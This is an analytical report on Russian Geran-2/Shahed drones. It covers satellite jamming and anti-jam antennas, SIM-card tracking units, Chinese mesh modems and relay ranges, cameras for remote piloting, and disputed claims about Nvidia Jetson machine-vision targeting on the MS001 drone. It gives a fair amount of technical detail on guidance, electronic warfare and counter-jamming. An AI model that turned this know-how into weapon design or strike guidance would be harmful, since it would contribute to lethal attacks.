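# Russian Shahed/Geran-2 drones with cameras, modems and AI targeting modules

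## The original Geran-2 and how its modifications are documented

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drone that flies to its target and explodes. Russia has launched it against Ukraine since September 2022 under the name Geran-2, and has built it domestically since 2023. In this report, Shahed-136 means a drone built in Iran and Geran-2 means one built in Russia. The original design flew to fixed coordinates without sensing its target. Since late 2023, Ukrainian investigators have found mobile-phone modems, cameras, radios and small computers in wreckage, which raises the question of how much of the targeting the drone now does itself.

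In June 2025 the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU), the country's military intelligence agency, reported that an Iranian-built Shahed-136 with the serial marking MS001 contained an Nvidia Jetson board, a small computer made for running AI. That finding is separate from the changes investigators have documented in large numbers on Russian-built Geran-2s, which are cameras and radios that let a person steer the drone.

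### The drone as it first flew

Ukrainian forces recovered the first publicly documented Geran-2 near Kupiansk, in eastern Ukraine, on 13 September 2022. Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reconstruct its history in *From Shahed to Geran* (2026). The drone was of Iranian origin but bore the Russian name. It was a fibreglass delta wing about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across, with a 50-horsepower piston engine at the back and a warhead of about 54 kg at the front.

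The Geran-2's performance is less certain than the many specification tables suggest. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, a data page, puts the weight at 200 kg, the speed at about 180 km/h and the range anywhere from 1,000 to 2,500 km. In RUSI's *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs* (2023), the missile engineer Uzi Rubin estimated a range of 1,350 to 1,500 km by scaling up the range of the smaller Shahed-131 to match the likely increase in fuel volume. Even the lower estimates are enough to cover most of Ukraine.

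A small rocket launches the drone from a rail or a truck and drops away, and the piston engine takes over. The drone then follows a route that its crew stored before launch. A satellite receiver calculates its position from GPS or the Russian equivalent, GLONASS. An inertial unit also estimates its position by measuring the drone's accelerations and adding them up from the known starting point. This needs no outside signal, but the estimate drifts. A constant error b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½bt² after time t, so an uncorrected error of a thousandth of gravitational acceleration grows to almost two kilometres in ten minutes. The satellite fixes continually correct this drift.

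The original Geran-2 had no camera and no link to an operator. According to Open Source Munitions Portal's 2025 visual guide, *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*, the drone cannot be piloted remotely. Bondar and Errera likewise describe the earliest Gerans as fire-and-forget weapons that could not signal whether they had arrived.

Rubin disagrees on one point, writing that the Shahed-136 carries a commercial communication device through which it could receive a new target in flight. He doesn't tie this to any particular wreck, and the same article treats every known use of the drone in Ukraine as a flight to a predetermined point. Still, there is some support for his claim. In July 2021 a drone of this family hit the tanker Mercer Street while it was moving, and Rubin calls it a mystery how, since the debris report mentioned no sensor. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* (2026) also notes a satellite-phone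 SIM card in at least one drone that Iran used against merchant shipping in 2023. Iran probably had a version with a communication link that Russia's first drones lacked.

At 180 km/h, the 2022 design took five hours to reach a target 900 km away. A transformer would still be there, but an air-defence truck might have moved, and the drone would then hit the place where it had stood. With no link to the drone, the launch crew couldn't call it back if they learned that the target was wrong, and if it disappeared on the way, they didn't learn where or why. Luftlage therefore objects to the common label "loitering munition", which properly means a weapon with a camera, a video downlink and an operator who can choose a target late. However, because it used no link, the Shahed-136 didn't have to stay within a few tens of kilometres of a ground station or relay, as most loitering munitions must.

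### Jamming, spoofing and the antenna race

Satellite navigation was the original Geran-2's weak point. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (Elmiger, Marti and Studer, 2025) explains that the signals travel so far that they arrive extremely faint. This allows two kinds of attack. A jammer drowns the signals in noise, while a spoofer transmits counterfeits, which it can do because civilian signal codes are public.

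When its satellite signal is jammed, a Shahed loses its position fixes and continues by inertial navigation, drifting further the longer the jamming lasts. Spoofing is worse, because the autopilot steers by the false signals. If they place the drone five kilometres east of its route, the autopilot turns west to correct, and the drone leaves its route while its instruments show it returning.

*Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) tracks the results through the autumn of 2024. On the night of 2 October, Ukraine listed 23 of 105 drones as "lost", meaning that they were neither shot down nor reached a target. Two months later, it listed 50 of 110. These Ukrainian figures cover only two nights and include decoys. Belarusian Hajun, an independent group that monitors military activity in Belarus, provides a partial check. It counted nine drones straying into Belarus in July 2024 and 151 in November.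 Russia was launching more drones by then, which would explain some of this roughly seventeenfold rise, but hardly all of it.

Russia has responded to jamming mainly with a better antenna, the controlled reception pattern antenna, which is a group of small antennas with electronics that combine their outputs. GPS World's *Anti-jam technology* explains how it works. The jammer and the satellites usually lie in different directions, so their signals reach the elements of the group in different orders. If the electronics shift the outputs by the right amounts before adding them, the jammer's signal cancels out and most of the satellites' signals remain. One element serves as the reference, and each of the others has an adjustable weight. Cancelling each jammer requires the weights to satisfy one equation, so N elements can cancel N − 1 jammers. This explains the rule CSIS gives, that four elements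 resist three sources of interference and eight resist seven.

In practice this is an upper limit. When the antenna blanks out a direction, it also loses the surrounding patch of sky, which sometimes contains a satellite. The layout of the elements also matters a great deal. CSIS cites what appears to be a Russian technical report on the Kometa-R8, an eight-element unit made by setting two four-element units side by side. The report attributes heavy losses to that layout and recommends a ring of eight instead. It is unclear whether the Geran-2 ever carried the side-by-side version. By January 2025 the Geran-2 was flying with a Chinese-made ring of eight, and by March with a 16-element version.

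Adding antenna elements helps less against spoofing than against jamming. Elmiger and colleagues note that the usual cancelling methods fail against a signal that imitates a satellite. This may partly explain why, after three years of better antennas, a Ukrainian air force official could still claim in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralises nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks, presumably those where the defence worked best. Luftlage, however, reports a general view that the antennas work well.

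### Two factories

About two months after the find at Kupiansk, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drones in Russia. The first plant, in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, began by assembling Iranian kits. Its drones carried the series letter Ы, which English-language sources often write as Y. In 2023 Kupol, a subsidiary of the state arms maker Almaz-Antey, opened a second plant in Izhevsk. Its К series replaced many of the Iranian parts with a Russian satellite receiver, flight controller and fragmentation warhead, and a Chinese copy of the engine.

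Bondar and Errera describe Izhevsk's drones as better made and Alabuga's as scrappier, with improvised parts strapped on to fix problems encountered at the front. When black paint for night attacks appeared in November 2023, Izhevsk painted the whole drone, while Alabuga at first painted only the underside. A phone modem in a 3D-printed box, taped to the tail fin of an Alabuga drone, appeared the same month. There are exceptions to this contrast, such as Izhevsk stacking two warheads back to back in one fuselage, and CSIS can't say whether the plants compete or cooperate.

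Alabuga's engineers test new parts in combat, then put the ones that work into series production and drop the rest. This cycle can be very short. One Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025 had a satellite receiver installed on 8 October. This practice makes it harder to work out what the Geran-2 can do, because an unfamiliar part in a wreck may be the first of thousands or a one-off experiment.

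Russia has also built jet-powered versions of the design, first the Geran-3 and then, in 2026, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which have new airframes. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Geran-4 relies on speed and altitude to get past Ukraine's cheap interceptors.

### How anyone knows what is inside

Nearly all of the evidence comes from wreckage that Ukrainians have recovered. Photographs of a new part tend to appear first on Telegram, often posted by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist known there as "Flash". News outlets then reprint his pictures, as Euromaidan Press does in *Ukraine inspects Russia's new Shahed-101—and finds every part is Iranian*. DIU works more systematically, taking weapons apart and listing their foreign components on its War and Sanctions portal. *Over 100 foreign components identified in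 Russian drones and missiles* (Hubina, 2025) summarises one batch of these listings, which covered two Y-series Geran-2s, another drone and a cruise missile. DIU added that "some" drones carried a South African laser rangefinder to set off the warhead above the ground. It named the rangefinder model but did not say how many drones had one.

A teardown of this kind proves that the part was aboard. If the part has a date stamp, it also shows the earliest date the drone could have been completed. Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) documents a voltage converter made in January 2023 and found in a Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces recovered that April. Iran had therefore built the drone, and Russia had fired it, within about three months of the converter's manufacture.

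Recovering a part does not establish what it did in flight. A circuit board reveals which software it ran only if the memory survives and someone reads it and publishes the result. A camera found in a crater doesn't show that its picture reached anyone. Careful reports therefore use conditional wording. When a Geran-2 came down in September 2025 with a modem, antennas and a forward-facing camera, Litnarovych (2025), in *Russia Equips Shaheds With Chinese Mesh Modems, Making Them FPV-Capable*, wrote that the set "could allow" an operator to steer, although the headline presents that capability as fact.

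Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, has the most careful sample for judging how many drones carry a given part. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, its study with Hayes (2025), analyses nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones that the group documented between 2022 and 2024. Russia launched more than 2,500 such drones in November 2024 alone, by President Zelensky's count. The group warns that its teams see only some of the recovered weapons, in widely varying condition, and that the data are not a baseline for everything in use.

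The sample is probably also skewed in two directions. Drones that reach their targets explode, so the intact ones investigators examine are mostly those that failed. If cameras help drones reach their targets, wreckage will understate how common cameras are. But people are more likely to photograph unusual drones than ordinary ones, which would have the opposite effect. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

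Some evidence comes from drones in use. When Ukrainian monitors intercept a drone's video signal in flight, they know that its transmitter was working at that moment, but the signal alone doesn't show who or what chose the target. Strike footage also helps, though much of it comes from the Russian defence ministry, which has little reason to publish misses. Analysts such as Luftlage and CSIS combine this evidence with leaked factory documents and images from interceptor drones. Their analyses provide most of the numbers and dates but rely on the same wreckage, so agreement between several analyses of one photograph is not independent confirmation.

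Most of these sources are Ukrainian, and Ukraine is a party to the war. It has reasons to stress how dangerous the drones are and how many Western parts they contain, and to keep quiet about what it has learned to defeat. This matters more for claims about what the parts can do than for evidence of which parts were found. Conflict Armament Research examines the wreckage physically, although in the April 2023 case its team arrived ten days after Ukrainian forces had collected the drone. The Open Source Munitions Portal gives the place, date and original source of its verified images where it can, so that outsiders can compare them (*About*). Photographs also have limits, and the portal warns in *Shahed-131/136 series* that even the two basic models can be hard to tell apart. A few wrecks never pass through Ukraine, such as that of an Iranian-made drone that struck Cyprus. A European industry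 source told AFP that it contained anti-jamming parts (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### Four steps from a stored route to a machine's choice

"AI drone" is too loose a term for sorting this evidence. What matters is who or what settles on the object that the drone hits, and four steps cover the possibilities:

1. Stored route: people choose coordinates before launch, and the drone flies to them.
2. Remote piloting: a person watches the drone's video and steers it into the target.
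3. Operator-selected homing: a person picks the target on the video, and the drone then follows it in by itself.
4. Machine target selection: the drone's software picks the specific object to strike, and no person confirms it.

One flight can combine several of these guidance methods. A Geran-2 might follow a stored route for two hours before an operator takes over for the last few minutes. That flight counts as remote piloting because the operator chose the target while piloting the drone. The 2022 drone could only follow a stored route. Wreckage can show that a later drone was equipped to do more, since a camera and a video radio are easy to recognise. It is much less useful for distinguishing operator-selected homing from machine target selection, because the two may use the same camera and computer and differ only in software.

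## Cameras and modems that let an operator steer the drone

### A phone modem held on with tape

In late November 2023, after what was then Russia's largest Shahed attack on Ukraine, technicians from Victory Drone, a Ukrainian drone-training company, found 4G phone modems in several of the wrecks. They found a SIM card from Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, inside. Tape held the parts in place, and a portable power bank supplied the electricity on at least one drone. The technicians thought the setup was an experiment rather than a factory product. *Russian drones use Ukrainian SIMs for flight guidance* (Luo, 2023) reported that Ukraine's air force confirmed the Kyivstar card but declined to say what it had learned.

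The War Zone's *Shahed-136 With Cellular Modem Found In Ukraine* discusses possible purposes for the modem. Russia might have wanted to locate its wrecks, although little remains of a drone that explodes. The modem might also have helped with navigation, since a phone network can estimate a handset's position from nearby masts. Even an occasional rough fix would limit the drift that jamming causes, but Russia would have had to connect the modem to the autopilot.

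A simpler use of the modem was tracking the drone in flight. Whenever the modem found a signal, it could send the drone's position in a short burst of data. The drone had probably hit its target if the bursts continued all the way there. If they stopped well short, air defences had probably shot it down at that point, and planners could send the next wave by a different route. Operators could also reroute the drone, but only in basic ways, such as telling it to switch to another stored route.

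Live piloting was unlikely because an operator needs video and the 2023 unit had no camera. Even with a camera, the drone would have had to send video without gaps or long delays over a phone network that Ukraine controls, while flying from mast to mast at 50 metres a second. After two more years of finds, Luftlage still found no evidence that Russia had achieved sustained real-time control of a Geran-2 over phone networks.

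Later evidence mostly suggests that Russia used the SIM cards to track the drones and, to a lesser extent, to help them navigate. Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, wrote that Russia used the cards to take bearings from phone masts and to send back flight data for planning follow-up strikes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Uses SIM Cards in Attack Drones*.

### The standard tracking unit

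In 2024, Russia tried two ways of getting pictures back from its drones. A few months after the Kyivstar find, a drone came down with a 4G modem and a video camera on top of its airframe. In September, a Geran from Alabuga carried a Starlink terminal, which could have sent video by satellite without using Ukrainian mobile masts. CSIS counts Starlink among the experiments that never reached series production on the Geran.

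By early 2025, Alabuga's drones carried a standard unit containing a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and two 3G/LTE modems from the Chinese firm ZTE. The unit held both Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards, so that one could serve if the other failed. Almost every Geran had this unit taped to its outside by June 2025, according to CSIS, and by the end of the year Russia was installing it inside the fuselage.

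In Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules*, Oleksandr Vysikan, chief forensic expert at a Kyiv research institute, said in June 2025 that the modules had previously turned up inconsistently, but that Russia had been adding them systematically for four or five months. The SIM cards came first from Kyivstar, then from Kazakh operators and finally from Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses European SIM cards to upgrade Shahed fleet, investigation finds* describes leaked documents obtained by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group. They show that an employee of the Alabuga plant tested SIM cards in Kazakhstan in July 2024, and that the plant drafted a plan to buy 2,000 cards registered to real people.

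The unit that Ukrainian sources call a "tracker" reports the drone's location through chatbots in ordinary messaging apps. The term doesn't mean that the Raspberry Pi follows a target in the camera image.

Sources disagree on whether the tracker also sends pictures. DIU reported in early 2025 that Russia combined the tracker with a webcam and disposable Telegram bots to film strikes, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Intelligence*. Vysikan said a few months later that only a few drones had carried such cameras and that Russia no longer used them. But Beskrestnov said in April 2026 that the SIM cards provide live video and remote control as well as flight data, as Euromaidan Press' *ISW* reports. The cards alone are not enough to settle this, because a clip of a strike can arrive late and in pieces, whereas piloting needs an unbroken picture.

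Phone operators can detect these SIM cards and cut them off. A network has to know which mast is serving each card to deliver data, so a card that moves from mast to mast at the speed of an aircraft stands out. Watling adds that this works only if phone operators cooperate well with the security services.

Ukraine can also disrupt the drones' connections without identifying individual SIM cards. It has blocked roaming for T2, the Russian operator whose cards Beskrestnov says every Shahed now carries, but drones flying along the border can still connect through Belarusian, Polish or Romanian networks. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's General Staff Plans to Restrict Mobile Internet During Russian Attacks* (2025) reported that the chief of the General Staff, Andriy Hnatov, had described plans to reduce 4G and 5G capacity locally. This would deny the drones a connection, but people in the area would lose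 mobile internet during an attack.

### The mesh modem and the camera

A mesh modem is a radio that relays other units' traffic as well as its own, so drones can form a chain back to the operator without needing phone masts. Russia first tried these modems on the Gerbera, a cheap foam drone that often serves as a decoy. In July 2025 Ukrainians began finding the same modems on Geran-2s.

Some of the units were labelled as HX-50 industrial modems for fixed sites. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP, 2025), following Ukrainian military analysts, identifies one from a Gerbera as the XK-F358, which the Chinese company Xingkai Tech sells for robots and uncrewed vehicles. That name may also be wrong in some cases. The modem that Zayakin and Ryan X (2026) examined from another Gerbera in *China's drone modem pipeline* was an XK F-359, a similar model that DIU's portal had listed as an F-358. Posing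 as a Russian military supplier, they got the manual and warehouse footage from Xingkai's director.

Software compresses the camera's picture, and the drone's modem transmits it to another drone or a ground station within range. Other modems relay it to the operator's screen. The operator's commands travel back the same way to the flight controller, which moves the control surfaces.

If one link in the chain drops, the network sends the traffic through another neighbour within range. Beskrestnov claims in dev.ua's *Mesh modems turn Shaheds into FPV drones* that information would still get through if Ukraine shot down up to 80% of the drones. That can only be true if the surviving drones are within range of one another. When no network path is left, the operator loses the picture. The drone still has satellite and inertial navigation, so it presumably continues along its stored route.

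Beskrestnov puts the modem's price at $7,000, and Militarnyi's *Russians Supplied with Chinese Radio Modems for Geran-5 Kamikaze Drones* puts it at $8,000. Zayakin and Ryan X obtained an invoice for 500 F-359s totaling about $2.87 million, or $5,740 each. Xingkai lists the F-358's output as 2 × 5 watts, roughly fifty times what a phone transmits. Beskrestnov gives data rates of 2 to 50 MB/s, depending on distance and jamming. Even the lowest rate is enough for compressed video.

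The first modems used frequencies between 1,300 and 1,500 MHz. By November 2025, Ukraine had recovered modems from another manufacturer that worked at 3,200–3,400 MHz and had detected similar ones transmitting at 2,700–2,900 MHz, according to *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025). A jammer built for the original band would not affect modems in either of these higher bands.

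The cameras vary just as much. Some are cheap security cameras that look straight ahead. The most sophisticated that CSIS describes, the Honpho TS130C-01, has thermal imaging, a laser rangefinder that reaches about three kilometres, and built-in computer vision. Russia has put cameras under the nose, in its tip and on top of it. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Upgraded Shahed "Ъ" Kamikaze Drone with Built-In Camera* describes a Geran-2 with a camera on a stabilised mount under the front of the fuselage. Some cameras face backwards and can't help an operator steer into a target, so a camera found in a wreck was not necessarily there for piloting. Beskrestnov said in August 2025 that the purpose of the new cameras was still unclear, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians Shahed UAVs now fly with cameras* (2025).

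In September 2025 Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet, concluded that Russia had moved from trials of the equipment to series production. CSIS found that Gerans of every series were part of the network by early 2026, though this doesn't mean every drone was. Luftlage finds the phone antennas on nearly all observed Geran-2s, but finds the antenna pair that goes with a mesh modem only on "a growing number" of those filmed by interceptor drones. Wrecks are a poor guide to how many drones carry modems and cameras, because these usually burn on impact, as Beskrestnov noted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with live targeting* (2025).

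Russia had a further reason to expand the network after 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine. *Дрони стають мережею* (Herts 2026), a Ukrainian translation of a study by the Kyiv analytical centre KI Insights, presents mesh radio as Russia's response to the block. But Geran-2s were carrying the modems seven months before it, so the block can only have sped up their adoption. The mesh modems that Russia uses cost $2,000 to $12,000, while a Starlink terminal suitable for a drone costs a little over $400.

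### Why the operator needs relay drones

At these frequencies radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them, however powerful the transmitter. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, two antennas can then just reach each other at

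d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

The radio line of sight between a drone at 1,000 m and a ground mast 30 m tall is about 4.12 × (31.6 + 5.5) ≈ 153 km. If the drone descends to 100 m, the distance falls to about 4.12 × (10 + 5.5) ≈ 64 km.

Hills and weak signals shorten both distances. An operator attacking something 100 km from the mast would therefore lose the picture during the final descent, when steering matters most. A second drone circling at 1,000 m solves this by relaying the signal. It can reach the mast and, by the same formula, a drone flying at 100 m as far as 171 km from the relay. Ukrainians have seen Gerans circling to relay commands. Since early 2026, Russia has also put mesh modems on some of its small Molniya drones. A Molniya relay costs $4,000 to $5,000, compared with about $1,000 for the ordinary model, according to dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175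 km*.

Xingkai advertises a range of up to 300 km, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*. By the formula, a drone without a relay would have to fly at about 4,500 m to be in sight of a 30 m mast that far away.

In June 2025 Beskrestnov said that the modem on a newly found drone with a camera and an AI module, apparently MS001, allowed control up to 150 km from the Russian border or the front line, and that airborne relays could extend this range (Hubina, 2025, *First AI-equipped, radio-controlled Russian Shahed drone discovered in Ukraine*). His figure almost exactly matches the line-of-sight limit for a drone at 1,000 m.

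Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) gives a similar distance for 2026, but for stable control through a chain of relays. It puts that range at up to 150–175 km from the farthest ground station, about twice the range documented in 2025, which implies only 75 to 90 km that year. Beskrestnov was probably describing what the radio could do in good conditions, and *KI Insights* what Russian crews usually managed.

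Still, operators steered some drones farther than 90 km in 2025. That December, a Russian channel published footage of strikes near Pryluky, two of which Luftlage places about 140 km from the nearest Russian or Belarusian border. Control at such distances was probably unusual in 2025 and became easier as Russia built radio towers near the front and along the Belarusian border. KI Insights cites a strike on 17 July 2026 in which a Russian unit piloted a Geran into a gas condensate facility in Poltava region, about 125 km from Russian-held territory.

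### Attempts on moving targets

Strikes on moving vehicles are the best sign that something corrected a drone's course in flight. On 2 December 2025 Beskrestnov published footage of a Shahed-type drone hitting the vehicle of a mobile fire team, a crew that shoots down drones, in Chernihiv region. Everyone survived. A Telegram channel linked to Ukraine's General Staff attributed the attack to mesh control but could not say whether the drone was a Geran-2 or a BM-35. UNITED24 Media's *Guided Shahed Makes Its First Kill Attempt* (2025) supports the attribution with modems found in earlier wrecks, not in this drone. Beskrestnov later reported that a drone under live control had struck an air-defence position (Euromaidan Press, *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders*).

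The evidence on trains is also indirect. On the night of 22–23 December 2025, a Geran-2 reportedly hit a moving train near Korosten, about 80 km from Belarus. Luftlage lists this among the signs that Russia was using mesh-equipped drones well behind the front. A few days later, President Zelensky said that Russia had put control or relay stations on the roofs of residential buildings in Belarusian border areas. Korosten would have been within reach of such a station, at least for a drone flying high or using a relay. Live control explains the hit much better than chance does, although this evidence includes no recovered modem or intercepted video of the strike.

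Footage of a hit can't show whether the operator steered all the way in or switched to operator-selected homing for the last few seconds.

Delay makes manual attacks on moving targets difficult. If the video and the operator's command together take a second to arrive, a Geran-2 flies 50 metres before it responds to what the operator saw. Trains are easier to hit than trucks because they are long and can't turn off the rails. Each relay adds delay, so KI Insights considers long relay chains poorly suited to precise attacks on fast-moving targets. It links these chains mainly to strikes on railway, fuel and energy sites.

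### What the link costs

The original Geran-2 emitted very little, which was one of its main advantages. A modem transmits in all directions, so Ukrainian receivers can detect the drone and estimate its position without using radar. Beskrestnov points out that an attacking drone can switch its modem on just before the strike. This gives receivers less time to detect it, but until then the operator can't see anything or redirect the drone. A relay has to keep transmitting throughout.

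Experts disagree about how well jamming works. To protect one target, a jammer near it only needs to overpower the signals reaching the attacking drone's own receiver, so that the drone can't receive commands from any neighbour. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* argues that the defender has to jam every drone in the network, but that is necessary only to shut the whole network down. Beskrestnov says his experiments have led to recommendations for jamming the attacking drone's receiver, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that Ukrainian manufacturers are testing countermeasures. Herts, however, wrote in October 2026 that Ukrainian electronic warfare still couldn't suppress mesh networks reliably.

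A $7,000 modem adds about a tenth to the cost of a drone that Ukrainian intelligence values at about $70,000, and the camera adds more. Luftlage also saw a supply risk because the modems observed by early 2026 seemed to come from a single producer. Zayakin and Ryan X now estimate Xingkai's share at about half, so Russia has probably reduced that risk.

Russia adds cameras and modems to put a person in control of a drone that used to fly alone. Even on the Geran that carries an air-to-air missile, the camera probably sends its picture to an operator who orders the launch, according to DIU's analysis in Euromaidan Press' *Soviet R-30 missiles, US electronics, Chinese mesh modems*. A drone that chose its own targets would have much less use for a video link, so cameras and modems in a wreck are evidence of remote piloting rather than autonomy. However, the same camera could also feed a computer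 that takes over when the link fails.

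## Onboard computers and what their machine vision does

### The drone marked MS001

In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down MS001, the Shahed-136 with a computer of this kind, in Sumy region in north-eastern Ukraine. Beskrestnov published photographs of the wreck. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Shahed Drones With Live Video Guidance at 150 km Range* reported that it was the first Shahed-type drone found in Ukraine with live video, direct radio control and a machine-vision module. DIU published a teardown on 27 June.

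Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* gives the fullest account of what DIU found. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and an infrared camera, which detects heat and so works at night. It also had a radio modem for sending video and flight data or controlling drones as a group, and an Iranian Nasir satellite receiver built to resist jamming.

*Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (War & Sanctions, 2025), an entry on DIU's parts portal, identifies the computer more exactly. Nvidia sells the developer kit for trying out designs, with the computer already mounted on a board with ordinary connectors. Manufacturers usually switch to the bare module when they build in quantity, so the kit may indicate a prototype or a small batch. Similarly, *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* (Cherevko, 2025) reports that Ukrainian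 intelligence believes Iran may have delivered such drones only recently and that Russia used them in combat without testing them first.

DIU judged the drone to be Iranian-built, based on its body material and the design and layout of its electronics. The Telegram channel Polkovnik GSh reached the same conclusion from the photographs. The Nasir receiver alone would have been weaker evidence, because Russia's first factory began by assembling Iranian kits. DIU acknowledged that some of the changes might be joint Russian-Iranian work. Its portal lists the computer under "Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001", which could mislead readers into thinking the board came from a Russian-built Geran-2.

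MS001 is probably a variant of the Iranian Shahed-236, which has an optical system in its nose, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance*. A photographer from the Russian agency RIA photographed a Shahed-236 in St Petersburg on 19 September 2024. Militarnyi also cites a 2022 document that describes a strike drone, a relay drone and a mobile control station. The document gives a range of 220 km under an operator's control and more than 1,000 km in autonomous mode. It puts the price for Russia at about $900,000, against $193,000 for a Shahed-136 in 2022, though Militarnyi suspects that the higher figure included licensing or the cost of setting up production. DIU's statement, as reported by Ukrinform, doesn't mention the Shahed-236.

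Reports disagree about whether the antenna has four elements or eight. Eight would make it harder to jam. Polkovnik GSh described eight elements, while the Telegram channels that Cherevko cites, eRadar and war_home, described a four-element antenna made by Tallysman. DIU, which had the drone, found four elements connected to an eight-channel version of the Nasir. Four elements that each receive two GPS bands, L1 and L5, would need eight channels, which might explain the discrepancy. Ukrinform also reports that DIU had confirmed the use of an eight-element ring like the Chinese ones on Russian-built drones, but does not make clear whether this applied to MS001.

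### From a picture to a steering command

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. In an infrared picture, each number corresponds roughly to the heat coming from one direction. Machine vision can use this grid in several ways.

A detector searches the whole picture for kinds of object. It is usually a neural network, which is software that developers train on thousands of labelled pictures until it labels most of them correctly. In each new picture, it draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a category, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software ignores any box that scores below a threshold set by the developers. Lowering the threshold means fewer real objects are missed but produces more false alarms. The score reflects how well the pixels fit what the network learned in training, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the label is right nine times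 out of ten.

An older method compares the picture directly with a stored image of the target. The software slides the stored image across the picture and calculates how well the two match at each position.

A tracker is simpler. It starts from one box and, in each new frame, searches nearby for the patch that most resembles the contents of the last box. It doesn't have to identify the object in the patch. The target's position in the picture shows how far the drone is off course, and the flight controller moves the control surfaces to correct the error. This repeats many times a second and needs no satellite signal or radio link.

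The tracker can't start until it has a first box around the target. This is called operator-selected homing if an operator draws the box on the video, and machine target selection if the software takes the box from the detector and no person confirms it. The rest of the process can be identical in both cases.

Machine vision works worse at a distance. Suppose an infrared camera has 640 pixels across a 30-degree field of view. At 5 km the picture is about 2,700 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 4 metres. A 20-metre locomotive seen from the side is then five pixels long, too few to tell it from a row of parked trucks. At 1 km it is 24 pixels long, which is much more workable. A narrower lens puts more pixels on the target but shows less of the surroundings, so the drone must already be pointing in nearly the right direction.

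Smoke can hide the target long enough for the tracker to start following the background instead. Infrared cameras can see through some kinds of smoke, but they lose objects that are about as warm as their surroundings. A detector can give a high score to a decoy with the right shape or a heater inside it. A network trained on trucks in summer may miss the same trucks under snow or netting, or confidently label something else as a truck.

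### Claims about what MS001 could do

DIU says, in Ukrinform's translation, that the computer compares the camera's picture with stored models for "additional guidance or automatic target selection". Additional guidance could mean homing in on a target that a person has already picked, while automatic target selection means that the software picks the target. Other accounts of the same findings differ. Militarnyi reports "autonomous object recognition", which is less than selection, since software can label a truck on an operator's screen without attacking it. Khrystoforov, in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, says the drone can recognise and strike "predefined targets", which could mean one particular building or every object of a certain kind.

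The hardware fits all of these descriptions, so choosing between them would require examining the software, as Ukrainian specialists later did with a Jetson from a small Molniya drone. None of these accounts of MS001 mentions such an examination. DIU said in June 2025 that its study was still under way. Seventeen months later, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) still gave the purpose as terminal guidance or automatic target selection.

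Polkovnik GSh claimed more narrowly that the Jetson was used for final target acquisition and worked as a homing system. This fits the rest of the equipment well, since an operator can pick the target over the video link and modem, and the computer can finish the attack if the link fails.

However, the software may be more autonomous than this. If MS001 is a Shahed-236, it was meant to fly more than 1,000 km without an operator, several times the reach of its radio link, so nobody could draw the first box around a target. The camera and computer would be useful only if the software could find a target by itself, or at least match the view against a stored picture of the place. But "autonomous mode" in the 2022 document may only mean flying to coordinates, as every Shahed-136 did.

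The channels that Cherevko cites claim more than Polkovnik GSh does. They describe a drone that can identify targets autonomously and hit things that give off heat, including engines, generators and people. An infrared camera shows all of these, but in the example above a person half a metre wide would fill less than one pixel at 1 km. A list of warm objects is also not evidence of what the software was trained to recognise.

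The boldest claims about the drones' autonomy come from a LinkedIn post by the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov, which is the basis of Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Klochkov wrote that MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", picks the most valuable target and adapts when the target manoeuvres. The article also repeats a claim that the drones operate in coordinated groups.

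The published evidence doesn't support most of Klochkov's list. Choosing the most valuable target would require software that ranks objects by value, and Klochkov doesn't indicate that anyone had found any. DIU had already described most of the parts in the post, so they add little new evidence. The group claim has slightly more support, because DIU listed group control as one possible use of the radio equipment. But DIU described only one drone, and the same equipment could have just carried video. Following a moving target is the most plausible item on the list, since an ordinary tracker can do it after an operator has chosen the target.

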